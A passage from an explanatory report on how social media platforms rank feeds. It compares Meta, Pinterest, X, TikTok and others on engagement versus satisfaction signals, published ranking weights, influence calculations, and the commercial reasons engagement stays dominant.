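The ranking formula gives a fixed bonus to predictions above 0.76 and a penalty that grows as predictions fall below 0.38, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a devoted user's probabilities all lie between 0.80 and 0.95, every video gets the same bonus and the order doesn't change. If a less committed user's probabilities range from 0.20 to 0.50, the penalties change the order based on differences between videos.

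The A/B test is therefore more informative than the forecasts. The question greatly improved forecasts of return, but it had at most a very small effect on return when Meta used it to rank videos. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030 percent, plus or minus 0.026. (The paper's text calls these changes percentage points, but sessions are a count, so they are probably percentages.) That is about one extra session for every 3,300, though the data are compatible with anything from one in 1,800 to one in 25,000. The published table includes only statistically significant results, so readers can't tell how many other measures the team checked.

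Other results were clearer. Reported content fell by 1.36 percent and "not interested" responses by 2.6 percent, both well outside the margin of error. People also skipped slightly fewer videos. With the new signal, people saw fewer videos they didn't want, and that may be the better reason to use it.

Meta has also reported that its User True Interest Survey model, trained on answers about interests, raised retention on Facebook. This can be consistent with the finding that such answers do not predict return, because forecasting a visit and ranking videos are different tasks. The basic forecasting model already had a month of viewing history, which contains much of what an interest answer would add about the person. A ranker has to compare videos the person has not seen, and the same answers can help with that. Better-matched videos could bring people back more often even if one answer about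 one video is useless for forecasting tomorrow's visit. The two teams may also have defined retention differently. Bakhshi and colleagues did not report ranking tests of the other two questions, so their paper does not show which of the three would have increased sessions most.

A company that rejects a satisfaction question because it fails to predict next-day return could therefore be rejecting a signal that would help even by the company's own standard. Asking people instead how likely they are to come back for more posts like the one they saw would also change what the survey measures, because they would be predicting their behaviour rather than evaluating the post. The person who unblocked a sink with the help of a 40-second video might honestly answer "unlikely" because the sink now works, even though the video was completely worth their time. A person who can't stop watching street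 fights, and regrets it, might honestly answer "very likely".

Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that this kind of ranking can resolve the old conflict between growth and responsibility. Their test improved both, but they had selected the question for its connection with growth. The conflict is most likely to appear where users' judgements don't match their return visits, as in the "bad for the world" tests, and choosing questions that predict return visits tends to exclude those judgements. The researchers do acknowledge that next-day forecasts and a two-week experiment cannot establish long-run value to users.

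### Saves, revisits and deeper sessions at Pinterest

Another approach is to find actions that precede return visits and train the ranker on them. Pinterest has published two papers on this since late 2025. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people save images, or Pins, to come back to them, but often do not. Only about 9 percent of saved Pins are tapped again within a week by the person who saved them.

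The team added an output to the ranking model that predicts whether someone will save a Pin and later revisit it. Tapping the saved Pin within the week or scrolling past it on the same day counted as a revisit. The value function weights this prediction 1.27 times as heavily as a save. Suppose a user has a 5 percent chance of saving Pin A and a 6 percent chance of saving Pin B, but would revisit 40 percent of saves like A and 10 percent of saves like B. If a save has weight 1, A scores 0.05 + 1.27 × 0.02 = 0.075 and B scores 0.06 + 1.27 × 0.006 = 0.068. Pin A now ranks above Pin B, although the user is less likely to save it.

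In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the number of active users rose by about 0.1 percent and total time spent by 0.39 percent. The test lasted four times as long as Meta's and measured active users directly. Jiang and colleagues also found that people who revisit a Pin soon after saving it are more active over the following month, though they warn that active people may simply come back sooner.

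The change increased saves most for subjects such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and reduced them for some others, including finance and health. People save many Pins about health, parenting and DIY but revisit a smaller share of them. Someone who saves instructions for building a shelf may need them only once, or may never build the shelf. Revisit counts don't distinguish these two cases, and a ranker that rewards revisits will place a picture of a beautiful house above the instructions in both.

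Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, searched more widely and considered about a thousand measures of behaviour on a single day. They studied Pinterest users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for measures that distinguished the 4 percent who went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

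The results depended on what the researchers compared each day with. More clicks in a day went with a higher chance of someone becoming a regular user, but with a lower chance once the team divided clicks by the number of Pins the person had seen and compared the result with that person's usual rate. Light browsing across many subjects also changed from a good sign to a bad one. Saves, and exploring from one Pin to related ones, were good signs under both methods.

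The team turned these findings into "downstream rewards", which credit a recommendation with what the user does later in the session. For saves, downloads and screenshots, the reward is

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where rᵢ is the value of the user's i-th later action and γ, a number up to 1, makes distant actions count for less. If γ is 0.9, a save is worth 1, and the user saves the third and fifth Pins they look at afterwards, the original recommendation earns 0.81 + 0.66 = 1.47. The engineers train the ranker to predict such rewards and add the predictions to the value function, with weights chosen to improve retention without reducing immediate engagement.

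In tests of three to four weeks, rewards based on downloads and screenshots increased "successful sessions" by 0.36 percent. Pinterest counts a session as successful if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a tap on a Pin, so this metric mixes retention with engagement. Weekly active users, a purer measure of retention, rose by about 0.1 percent. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the gains is that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, and longer sessions to a faster return. Their data for this explanation are observational, and longer sessions are an ambiguous sign because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions also get longer when content becomes harder to stop looking at.

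The first version of Pinterest's penalty for brief taps treated any tap on a Pin that lasted less than a second, with no valuable action afterwards, as a sign of a bad recommendation. Results for the home feed improved overall, but the team later found that retention was declining among less active users, for whom a tap of half a second or more often led to something useful. A short test that looked only at the home feed's average would not have revealed this decline. The team lowered the threshold for less active users to half a second, and in a month-long test the trend in active users was positive for both groups.

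## Which signals carry the most weight in practice

Companies use some metrics to rank items and others to decide which version of the ranker to keep, so a claim that one signal dominates could refer to either use.

A signal dominates a ranking if changing its predictions would reorder the feed more than changing any other signal's predictions. A metric dominates a company's decisions if the company drops changes that lower that metric even when other metrics improve. An outsider needs the formula and the predictions that go into it to identify the dominant signal, and a record of how the company decided when two metrics conflicted to identify the dominant metric. Companies seldom publish either kind of evidence, and X is the only large platform that has published most of its formula.

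### The weights Twitter published in 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on GitHub in March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted that the release lacked key parameters, model weights and the data. The most informative item was a short file describing the "Heavy Ranker", the model that scored tweets for the For You feed. Early readers of the file reported that the model gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a retweet.

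Twitter soon replaced the list. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduced the revised version, which gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. People still cite the number 27 because a reply in the revised list is worth 27 times as much as a like.

It is unclear how closely the live system followed this list. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an outside analysis of the code, the weights in the main repository were all placeholders of zero, and the listed values came from a separate repository for training the model. Twitter could also change the weights at any time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned that platforms often do this, so the list would go out of date unless Twitter maintained it.

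According to Twitter's file, its engineers originally set the weights so that each action's weighted probability would contribute about the same amount to the average score. They then adjusted the weights periodically to improve platform metrics, which are not named in the file. A large weight was therefore mainly a correction for rarity. If people like 27 times as many tweets as they reply to, a reply needs 27 times the weight of a like to contribute equally.

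### How much a weight moves a post

Equal average contributions do not give two signals equal influence. If every candidate had exactly a 2 percent chance of a reply, the reply term would add 0.27 to every score and leave the order unchanged. A signal affects the order only through differences between candidates. A simple measure of its influence is

influence = weight × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction across one user's candidates. The result is how many points a post gains when that prediction is one standard deviation higher than average.

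The next table applies this to Twitter's revised weights. The spreads are invented, since Twitter published none, and are in percentage points.

| Predicted action | Weight | Spread (σ) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4 | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4 | 0.054 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| Visit to the author's profile, with a like or reply there | 12 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
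| Opening the conversation, with a like or reply there | 11 | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| Opening the conversation and staying two minutes | 10 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| Watching half of a video | 0.005 | 20 | 0.001 |
| Negative feedback ("show less often", block, mute) | −74 | 0.03 | −0.022 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001 | −0.004 |

The report term has by far the largest weight, 27 times that of a reply, but only about a fifteenth of a reply's influence. A like has one of the smallest weights but about as much influence as negative feedback.

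These figures describe typical posts, but a tweet with a one in a thousand chance of being reported by the user loses 0.37 points, almost seven times what a one-standard-deviation rise in the reply prediction would add. The report term has little effect on most posts but pushes a few far down the feed. The influence of a signal also depends on the user. Someone who never replies has a predicted reply rate close to zero for every tweet, so the weight of 13.5 has almost no effect on their feed.

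Predictions are also correlated, which matters for posts that make people angry. Suppose a tweet is one standard deviation above average for both predicted replies and predicted negative feedback. It gains 0.054 points for the replies and loses 0.022 for the negative feedback, a net gain of 0.032. With these standard deviations, Twitter would have had to change the weight on negative feedback from −74 to −180 for the two to cancel out. The Knight Institute approved of the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people teach the system what they don't want, but it is impossible to tell from the weight alone whether it was high enough.

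### X's code in 2026

X, formerly Twitter, published a new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). One large neural network, adapted from the language model Grok, now made the predictions. The January documentation listed the fifteen actions mentioned earlier, and the code X released on 15 May included nineteen, according to the walkthrough *X just open sourced its algorithm*. In both releases, X described the score as a weighted sum but did not disclose the weights.

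X added them on 13 August. A Russian trade article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), and a marketing agency's post, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), give the same figures for the actions they both list. A like has the same weight as in 2023, so the two columns are easy to compare.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
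| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | | 5 |
| Sharing in a private message | | 5 |
| Sharing by copying the link | | 20 |
| Following the author | | 4 |
| Profile visit | 12 | 0 |
| Each second of viewing time | | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74 for all three | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Many users misread this, divided 234 by 0.5, and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers corrected them the next day in a comment added to the code, where they also explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the average chance of a like is L, likes add 0.5 × L to the average score, and reports subtract less than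 234 × L/1,000, or 0.234 × L. At average probabilities, the report term is therefore less than half the size of the like term.

Viewing time, by contrast, has more influence than its tiny weight suggests, because the model predicts it in seconds, which can vary much more than a probability. Ten more seconds of predicted viewing add 0.04 points to a post's score, as much as an increase of 8 percentage points in the chance of a like or 0.8 percentage points in the chance of a reply. In 2023 the Knight Institute praised Twitter for apparently not predicting whether people would pause on a tweet, because they also pause on trashy content that they would never choose to share. X now makes that prediction but gives it a weight of zero, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's reading of the code with help from AI.

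In the 2026 code, when a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X squeezes the total into a narrow band just above zero and ranks the post below every post with a positive total. For example, a post with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply earns 0.05 points from the two combined. A 0.12 percent chance of "not interested" would subtract slightly more than that and drop the post to the bottom. Explicit rejection could therefore matter a great deal on X, even though it is rare. How often it does depends on predictions that X has not published.

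Several rules then change the result without predicting anything. X multiplies the score by 0.75 unless the post is an original from an account the viewer follows, so a stranger's post needs a third more points to draw level. For an author who already has k posts higher in the ranking, the multiplier is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

which gives 0.625 for the second post and about 0.44 for the third. A second post by the same author would have to gain 60 percent more points than an equally good post by somebody new. For a prolific author, this rule can easily matter more than the difference between a strong and a weak reply prediction.

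### X's corrections to the reply signal

X's most revealing change was to the weight it gives predicted replies. The audit by Epstein and colleagues, published in August 2026 but based on feeds from 2024, found that replies had almost no relation to people's stated values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the study was out of date. In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait and said the company had known that angry replies brought people more of the same. He wrote that a month earlier X had given the prediction "a 15x boost" for posts by friends.

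In its published code, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original, which quadruples the weight. After the discount for strangers, a 2 percent chance of a reply adds 0.4 points to a friend's original post and 0.075 to a stranger's. This ratio of more than five to one favors friends more strongly than Facebook's MSI formula did, which applied a factor of 0.3 to strangers.

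Bier claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. X has published no measurement to support this, and Engadget's writer had not noticed a difference in his own feed. The remedy is informative whatever the size of its effect, because X's staff had identified a form of engagement that misrepresented what people wanted and made its weight depend on who wrote the post.

Later releases continued in the same direction. Mick, who reads each version with an AI model's help, describes one from late 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X had begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and according to its documentation, such posts would get no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this was already in force, because the final switch is not in the public code. If it is in force, X's judgement of a post's quality now determines whether its predicted replies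 count.

Mick also reports that the weight on "not interested" changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and presents this as a heavier penalty. But the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. These figures rest on one person's reading, but they show that a change in one published weight can easily mislead when other weights have changed too.

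### Surveys in X's feed

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X sometimes shows users a survey in the twelfth position of the feed. The same account counts about sixty predictions in the August code, and the ones it names are all actions or viewing times. The agency's list of twenty weights has no survey term, and neither did the nineteen predictions in the May release. X may use the answers to compare versions of the feed in A/B tests, as TikTok does, but nothing in these readings of the code suggests that a satisfied answer raises a post's score.

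The release has gaps. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X kept private the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that publication would help people evade them. Leibniz-HBI had earlier complained that Grok's part in prioritising posts was unclear. X supplied artificial data and small versions of its model, so outsiders can run the code and check how the formula combines its inputs. But they cannot calculate the influence column for any actual user, because they do not have the spread of real predictions across real candidates.

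### What other companies disclose about their formulas

TikTok's formula became public through a leak. Ben Smith of the New York Times described an internal document for employees in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), which gave the score of a video as

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(play time) × V(play time) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E(play time) is the expected viewing time, and each V is a weight, or "value", that the document left blank. The document called the equation highly simplified and said the real one followed the same logic.

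TikTok's simplified formula for new staff is good evidence that viewing time, likes and comments are central, but poor evidence that other terms are absent. Every term in it is a form of engagement, and critics often cite it as proof that TikTok ignores everything else. That was wrong by 2024, if it was ever right, because TikTok's value function also had terms for predicted survey answers.

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says the models predict what users will find "most relevant and valuable", and in the next sentence that they help select what users are most likely to engage with. Meta treats the two as the same on this page, although its own surveys measure the difference between them. Meta also says that pressing "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the score of that post and similar ones, so these controls are direct inputs to the ranking.

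In October 2026 Facebook extended these controls. Users can now describe what they want to see in their own words, and a language model turns the request into recommendations within the same session, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026). Meta says ranking otherwise infers interests from thousands of signals, including what people like, comment on and watch. A typed request for fewer celebrity videos is a much clearer signal than skipping such a video. But most people will presumably type nothing on most days, and Meta does not say how ranking weighs a month-old request against more recent viewing.

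Meta described the effect of its survey predictions as a "modest boost". At Kuaishou, the satisfaction branch helps train the ranker, but its output does not order the feed. Both descriptions suggest that these signals play a secondary role, but neither company has published the weights or the spread of the scores. Even a modest boost could decide the order of many videos if their other scores were nearly equal.

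Survey terms can also have less influence than they appear to. Meta's survey model takes predictions of engagement as inputs, so its output partly repeats information already in the ranking score. If the survey prediction has a correlation of 0.9 with the rest of the score, the part of it that is independent has a spread of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44, times the original. More than half of the term's apparent influence then goes into promoting posts that would have ranked highly anyway.

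### Launches in which metrics disagreed

The weights in a formula are the result of earlier launch decisions, and one or two metrics may have settled those.

Facebook's leaked documents are the clearest evidence about such conflicts. The company limited the demotion in the "bad for the world" tests to protect the number of sessions, and it limited Anna Stepanov's plan to slow false posts to protect meaningful social interactions (MSI). The documents on both cases date from 2020 and record what someone at the company said about the trade-off at the time, so they are better evidence than any general statement of values.

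Companies did not always put activity first. Facebook stopped rewarding predicted comments on political posts, and YouTube kept demoting tabloid-style videos while watch time was down. In both cases, the company had already decided that a category of content was a problem. The documents show much less willingness to accept fewer sessions in order to improve viewers' satisfaction with posts in general.

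Technical papers from companies are less useful for learning which metric has priority than their precise results suggest. Satisfaction and engagement rose together in the tests at Kuaishou and Meta, so neither company had to choose between them. Companies have little reason to publish a test in which satisfaction rose and viewing fell, whether or not they launched the change, so such conflicts rarely appear in published tests.

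The stated rules for choosing weights are more useful. Pinterest requires that downstream rewards not reduce immediate engagement, which limits how much weight those rewards can get even though retention is the target. Under such a rule, the weight on a survey signal would be raised only until it began to reduce clicks or saves.

Court cases have also made company documents public. In October 2024 NPR reported on material from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok that was still readable because officials had redacted it improperly. The documents concerned a tool that let teenagers limit their daily use, with a default of an hour. In TikTok's tests, the tool reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee described the aim as contributing to daily active users and retention.

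TikTok replied that the state had picked misleading quotations out of old documents. That objection has some merit, because a complaint is written to win a case and two employees' messages do not establish company policy. The test result is harder to dismiss. A feature that lowers use by less than 2 percent does little of what its name implies. A company that judged it by how much it reduced use would have had to redesign it, though it could count as a success by the standard the second employee gave.

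### What companies report to investors

In their company-wide quarterly results, Meta reports how many people use at least one of its apps each day, Snap reports daily active users, and Pinterest reports monthly active users. Alphabet reports YouTube advertising revenue and occasionally some viewing figures. The results of all four lack a regular measure of how satisfied people are with their feeds.

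Companies also report time spent, usually as a percentage change. In July 2025 Meta told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5 percent on Facebook and 6 percent on Instagram during the quarter. It cited these increases as evidence that its spending on AI was paying off.

X no longer publishes quarterly results, but its owner, Elon Musk, releases selected figures. In October 2026 he announced one model that would predict viewing time more accurately and another that would retrieve posts people were likely to read to the end. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that he also shared a chart of "user active seconds" and claimed they were reaching new highs almost every day. He used total seconds to show that the feed was improving, but nobody outside X has verified the chart, and X has not said how much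 weight the new models carry relative to likes and replies.

TikTok's leaked document is more explicit than any of these. Smith reports that, according to the document, TikTok's ultimate goal was growth in daily active users, and it chose to optimise two metrics, retention and time spent, to reach it. The likes and comments in the formula are therefore means to that end by TikTok's own account.

Reports to investors show how a company wants outsiders to judge it, and only indirectly what its engineers pursue. Revenue matters more to shareholders than any count of users, yet no public description of a value function ranks ordinary posts mainly by revenue. Similarly, YouTube may care about its daily users even though Alphabet doesn't report them. These reports support the view that companies expect to be judged on retention and time spent, but they don't show how a team resolves conflicts between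 metrics.

### The evidence for satisfaction

YouTube disputes that engagement comes first, saying its recommendations aim at long-term viewer satisfaction. It has long used predicted survey responses, which is consistent with this claim.

YouTube might use satisfaction to judge the whole system while still ordering home pages mainly by watch history, which is roughly what its help pages describe. The examples YouTube offers don't isolate satisfaction either, because each change eventually increased retention or watch time. A more convincing example would be a change that viewers rated higher and that YouTube kept even though it permanently reduced how long they watched.

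At the workshop documented by Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items, so surveys are normal practice and feeds do not run on clicks alone. But this count does not show how much the surveys affect what appears in the feeds. A platform would be among the five whether its survey term reordered one post in a thousand or half of them.

Explicit negative feedback may be the strongest counterexample to the dominance of engagement, at least at X. People who press "not interested" are judging the post, much as they would in a survey, and X gives its prediction of that response enough weight to push a post to the bottom of the ranking. TikTok also subtracts from a post's score for predicted complaints. These signals help keep out posts people would reject, but they do much less to find the posts people would value most, because a feed with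 no annoying posts can still be a waste of time.

The evidence suggests that different signals matter most for different decisions, rather than one metric dominating them all. Predicted engagement has the most influence on which acceptable posts rank higher, although X is the only platform where outsiders can read nearly all of the terms in the ranking formula. Retention and time spent probably matter most for launch decisions and company goals, with good evidence at Facebook and thinner evidence elsewhere. Survey predictions and quality scores move posts up or down within the limits set by these other signals. This ordering is least certain at YouTube, which has long used satisfaction but has published no weights.

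### The platforms compared

In the table, "strong" means that the formula or a record of decisions is public, "moderate" means that a company's technical papers or a partial leak describe the system, and "weak" means that outsiders mostly have to take the company's word.

| Platform | Signals disclosed | Role of surveys | Are the weights public? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 100 predictions, including comments, viewing and "worth your time"; typed requests since October 2026 | Predicted interest affects retrieval and gives a modest boost in ranking | Old MSI points leaked; current weights secret | Strong for 2018 to 2021, moderate since |
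| Instagram | On Explore, clicks, likes and "see less" | Track bad experiences; role in ranking unclear | No, only the form of the formula | Moderate |
| YouTube | Watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, negative feedback | Predicted ratings have been a ranking input for years | No | Moderate on method, weak on influence |
| X | About twenty weighted actions, including viewing time and four kinds of rejection | Appear in the feed, with no known term in the score | Yes, since August 2026 | Strong on the formula, weak on influence and launches |
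| TikTok | Likes, comments, plays, viewing time, predicted complaints | Predicted answers are terms in the score | No | Moderate |
| Kuaishou | Viewing and other behaviour, questionnaire answers | Help to train the main ranker | No | Moderate |
| Pinterest | Taps, saves, revisits, later actions in a session, visual quality | Train a quality score for images | One ratio: a revisited save counts 1.27 times a save | Moderate |

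## Why engagement remains the main training signal

Engagement still has the most influence on how feeds rank posts, even at companies that also survey their users. Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, told Hendrix in 2024 that engagement terms had always dominated ranking and still did. People give several compatible reasons for this, but the reasons call for different remedies. If companies rely on engagement because they have too few survey answers, better models should gradually reduce its weight. But if they rely on it because their rivals do, no company will reduce its weight much on its own.

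### Plentiful labels about each viewer

Every view produces an engagement label, even if the viewer swipes away after three seconds, whereas Kuaishou receives less than one survey answer per 10,000 views. People also rarely use the buttons that express a judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any ranking controls other than following accounts. In 2022 Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Quality scores cover every post but don't reflect differences in users' tastes.

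Engagement data also involves less guesswork than surveys, because a viewer's own history of watching and skipping is direct evidence about that viewer. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) points out that to apply survey answers to people who didn't answer, a company has to find respondents who resemble them in the relevant way, which might be a shared hobby or city.

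More data reduces random error, however, and does nothing about systematic error. Suppose 60 percent of a video's viewers are satisfied with it, and the company's estimate from their behaviour is always 10 percentage points too high, however many views it uses. An estimate from n survey answers has a typical error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

which comes to 10 points when n is 24. At Kuaishou's rate, 24 answers take more than 240,000 views, so for most videos the biased estimate is the more accurate one. A model that pools answers about similar videos needs far fewer for each. Scarcity is therefore a good reason to feed engagement predictions into a survey model, as Meta does for Reels, but a weaker reason to give the finished survey prediction only a small weight.

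### Feedback within seconds

A video posted at noon may have 20,000 views by the evening. The company then has 20,000 watch times but, at Kuaishou's rate, at most one or two survey answers, and it cannot know whether the viewers will feel better or worse over the next two weeks. By the time a well-being survey could detect anything, the video will be old and engineers will have changed the ranker several times.

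Satisfaction with a single video is quick to measure, while overall satisfaction and well-being take weeks. Kuaishou's viewers answer survey questions while the video is still playing, and Li and colleagues train the ranker on the answers as they arrive. Some platforms instead ask people about their last session when they next open the app. One platform at the workshop recommended these surveys as a way to connect questions about single items with questions about people's lives.

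Labels collected within seconds miss what viewers learn later. A viewer can judge a joke at once but may need a month to discover that a diet doesn't work. A ranker trained on these labels therefore can't tell sound advice from advice that only looks good.

### Feeds that people come back to

In long-running experiments at several companies, people with chronological feeds visit less often than people with the ordinary ones. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix there is a good argument that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it. Netflix engineers wrote in 2015 that increases in viewing time were strongly correlated with better retention, so they compared versions of their recommender on viewing as well as on cancellations.

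These results are a reason to keep engagement in the formula, but they don't justify any particular weight. No company is known to have published a year-long comparison with a feed ranked mainly by survey predictions. Companies also lack an agreed method for finding the weights that maximise retention, so today's weights may depend heavily on the ones earlier engineers started with. If a team changes the formula in small steps and keeps only those that do no harm within two weeks, it may never reach a very different formula that would retain more users, because the intermediate steps reduce activity at first.

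### Advertising

Critics' simplest explanation is that platforms sell attention. In outline,

revenue = daily users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

If users spend 10 percent more time on a platform and nothing else changes, revenue rises by 10 percent. Meta and other companies report time spent to investors, which suggests that they expect investors to connect it to revenue.

Longer visits don't always bring in more revenue, because other things often change too. In an invented example, 1,000 people use an app for 30 minutes a day, or 30,000 minutes in all. A new ranker lengthens their visits by 4 percent but drives away 5 percent of them, leaving 950 people who spend 31.2 minutes each, or 29,640 minutes in all. If revenue follows total time, it falls even though visits are longer. Facebook's switch to meaningful social interactions may have raised revenue while time on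 the platform fell.

Netflix carried no advertisements in 2015 but still judged its recommender partly by viewing time, so advertising is not the only reason to want more viewing. An extra hour of viewing earns a subscription service nothing if the subscriber is certain to renew, whereas an advertising platform can sell ads during that hour. If advertising drives ranking, we would therefore expect platforms to lengthen the sessions of their most loyal users even when this makes them no more likely to return. A platform that cared only about retention would have no reason to do this. Records of which ranking changes companies chose to launch would show whether they do it, but companies keep those records private.

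### Two-week tests and half-yearly goals

Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks and measure a team's combined work over six to twelve months. An engineer might have to choose between a change that adds 0.3 percent to sessions by June and one that loses 0.4 percent this spring but gains 1 percent in two years. Only the first would help the team meet its goal. Iyer told Hendrix that many people optimise for the short term because it is more convenient, and that "nobody knows what actually will be good in two years".

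Bonuses would strengthen this preference if they depend on a team's goals. They plausibly do, but companies don't publish how they calculate ranking engineers' bonuses, so there is much better evidence about teams' goals than about their pay.

Short tests explain why general well-being has so little influence on launches, but a week is long enough to measure satisfaction with individual videos. Kuaishou reported more satisfied answers after seven days, and a company could require every launch to raise such answers without lengthening its tests. The length of tests therefore doesn't explain why Facebook, which had users' own judgements of posts, overruled them when sessions fell.

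Engagement may remain the main training signal partly because engineers find it easier to defend. They know how to predict a click and can check the prediction the same day. A judgement about quality is harder to validate and open to charges of paternalism or political bias. In 2020 Facebook told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of what users preferred. Another reason, according to Stray, is that companies don't share their experiments, so a medium-sized platform that can't run long tests may not know which quality signals would improve its own retention.

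### Rivals for the same hours

TikTok attracted people by showing them strangers' videos, chosen by how each viewer had responded to earlier ones, and Meta launched Reels to compete. Arcamona and colleagues describe the wider change as a move from ranking by who knows whom (the "social graph") to ranking by what each item is about (the "content graph"). The companies seem to be competing for the same time, since people whom researchers paid to leave Instagram spent all the time they freed on other apps.

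Meta's settlement of a child-safety lawsuit in August 2026 suggests that it worries about losing users' time to competitors. KMUW's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta accepted a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". As a hypothetical example, if only Meta restricts teenagers, it might lose 20 minutes a day from each of them, 10 to sleep and homework and 10 to TikTok. If TikTok does the same, Meta would lose only the 10 minutes that go to sleep and homework.

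Meta's references to its rivals don't prove that competition forced its decision, because Meta also gains whenever they bear the same costs. Competition favours engagement only to the extent that people choose apps by temptation, as they partly do in Anwar and colleagues' model. If people chose by how they felt afterwards, competition would push every platform to improve users' answers to its surveys. Competition from TikTok can't explain how training on engagement began, since YouTube was treating clicks as evidence of interest long before TikTok existed.

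### The weights a satisfied-viewer purist would choose

Even a designer with no advertisers, rivals or impatient managers might give engagement the larger weight. Suppose this designer wants only to show people what they truly value. Predicted engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with true value, predicted survey answers have a correlation of 0.2 with it, and the two predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. With all three measured in standard deviations, the regression formula used earlier for retention gives

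engagement weight = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.27

survey weight = (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.07

Engagement gets four times the weight of the surveys, although its correlation with value is only one and a half times as large. This is because most of the information about value in the survey predictions is already in the engagement predictions, and the formula gives the surveys weight only for the information they add.

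The values of 0.3 and 0.5 are invented. The 0.2 matches a figure that one platform gave Cunningham and colleagues, but that figure was the correlation between predicted and actual answers. The model's correlation with true value could be higher or lower. If people's answers are accurate apart from random slips, such as careless taps, the model is better than that figure suggests. For example, if answers have a correlation of two-thirds with true value, a correlation of 0.2 with the answers implies one of 0.2 ÷ ⅔ = 0.3 with true value. If the model has instead learned errors that many people share, such as loyalty to a favourite creator, its correlation with true value could be well below 0.2.

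The table shows how much depends on this. Engagement's correlation with value stays at 0.3 throughout.

| Surveys' correlation with value | Surveys' correlation with engagement | Engagement weight | Survey weight | Combined score's correlation with value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.300 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.306 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.332 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.346 |
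| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.416 |

In the original example, adding the survey predictions raises the correlation with value from 0.300 to 0.306, and a team might reasonably decide that this is not worth the effort. The gain is more than five times as large if the surveys overlap less with engagement, even if they are no more accurate. Companies make this overlap harder to reduce when they use engagement predictions as inputs to the survey model.

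This overlap also means that engagement influences the feed through the satisfaction term. With a correlation of 0.5, a post that is one standard deviation higher on predicted engagement will typically be half a standard deviation higher on predicted satisfaction, so its score rises by 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.07, or about 0.30. If a company removed engagement from its value function but kept satisfaction, it would still be ranking posts partly by engagement.

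### The companies' case and the critics' case

The weight a company gives engagement doesn't show what the company cares about, because a designer whose goal is user satisfaction might also weight engagement heavily. Companies describe engagement as a means to other goals. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write that Instagram's goal in ranking is to create value for users, not to keep them on the platform as long as possible. They regard engagement as a strong sign of value, to be considered alongside surveys and other research. They also point out that Instagram refuses to recommend some sensational or misleading posts, no matter how much engagement they attract.

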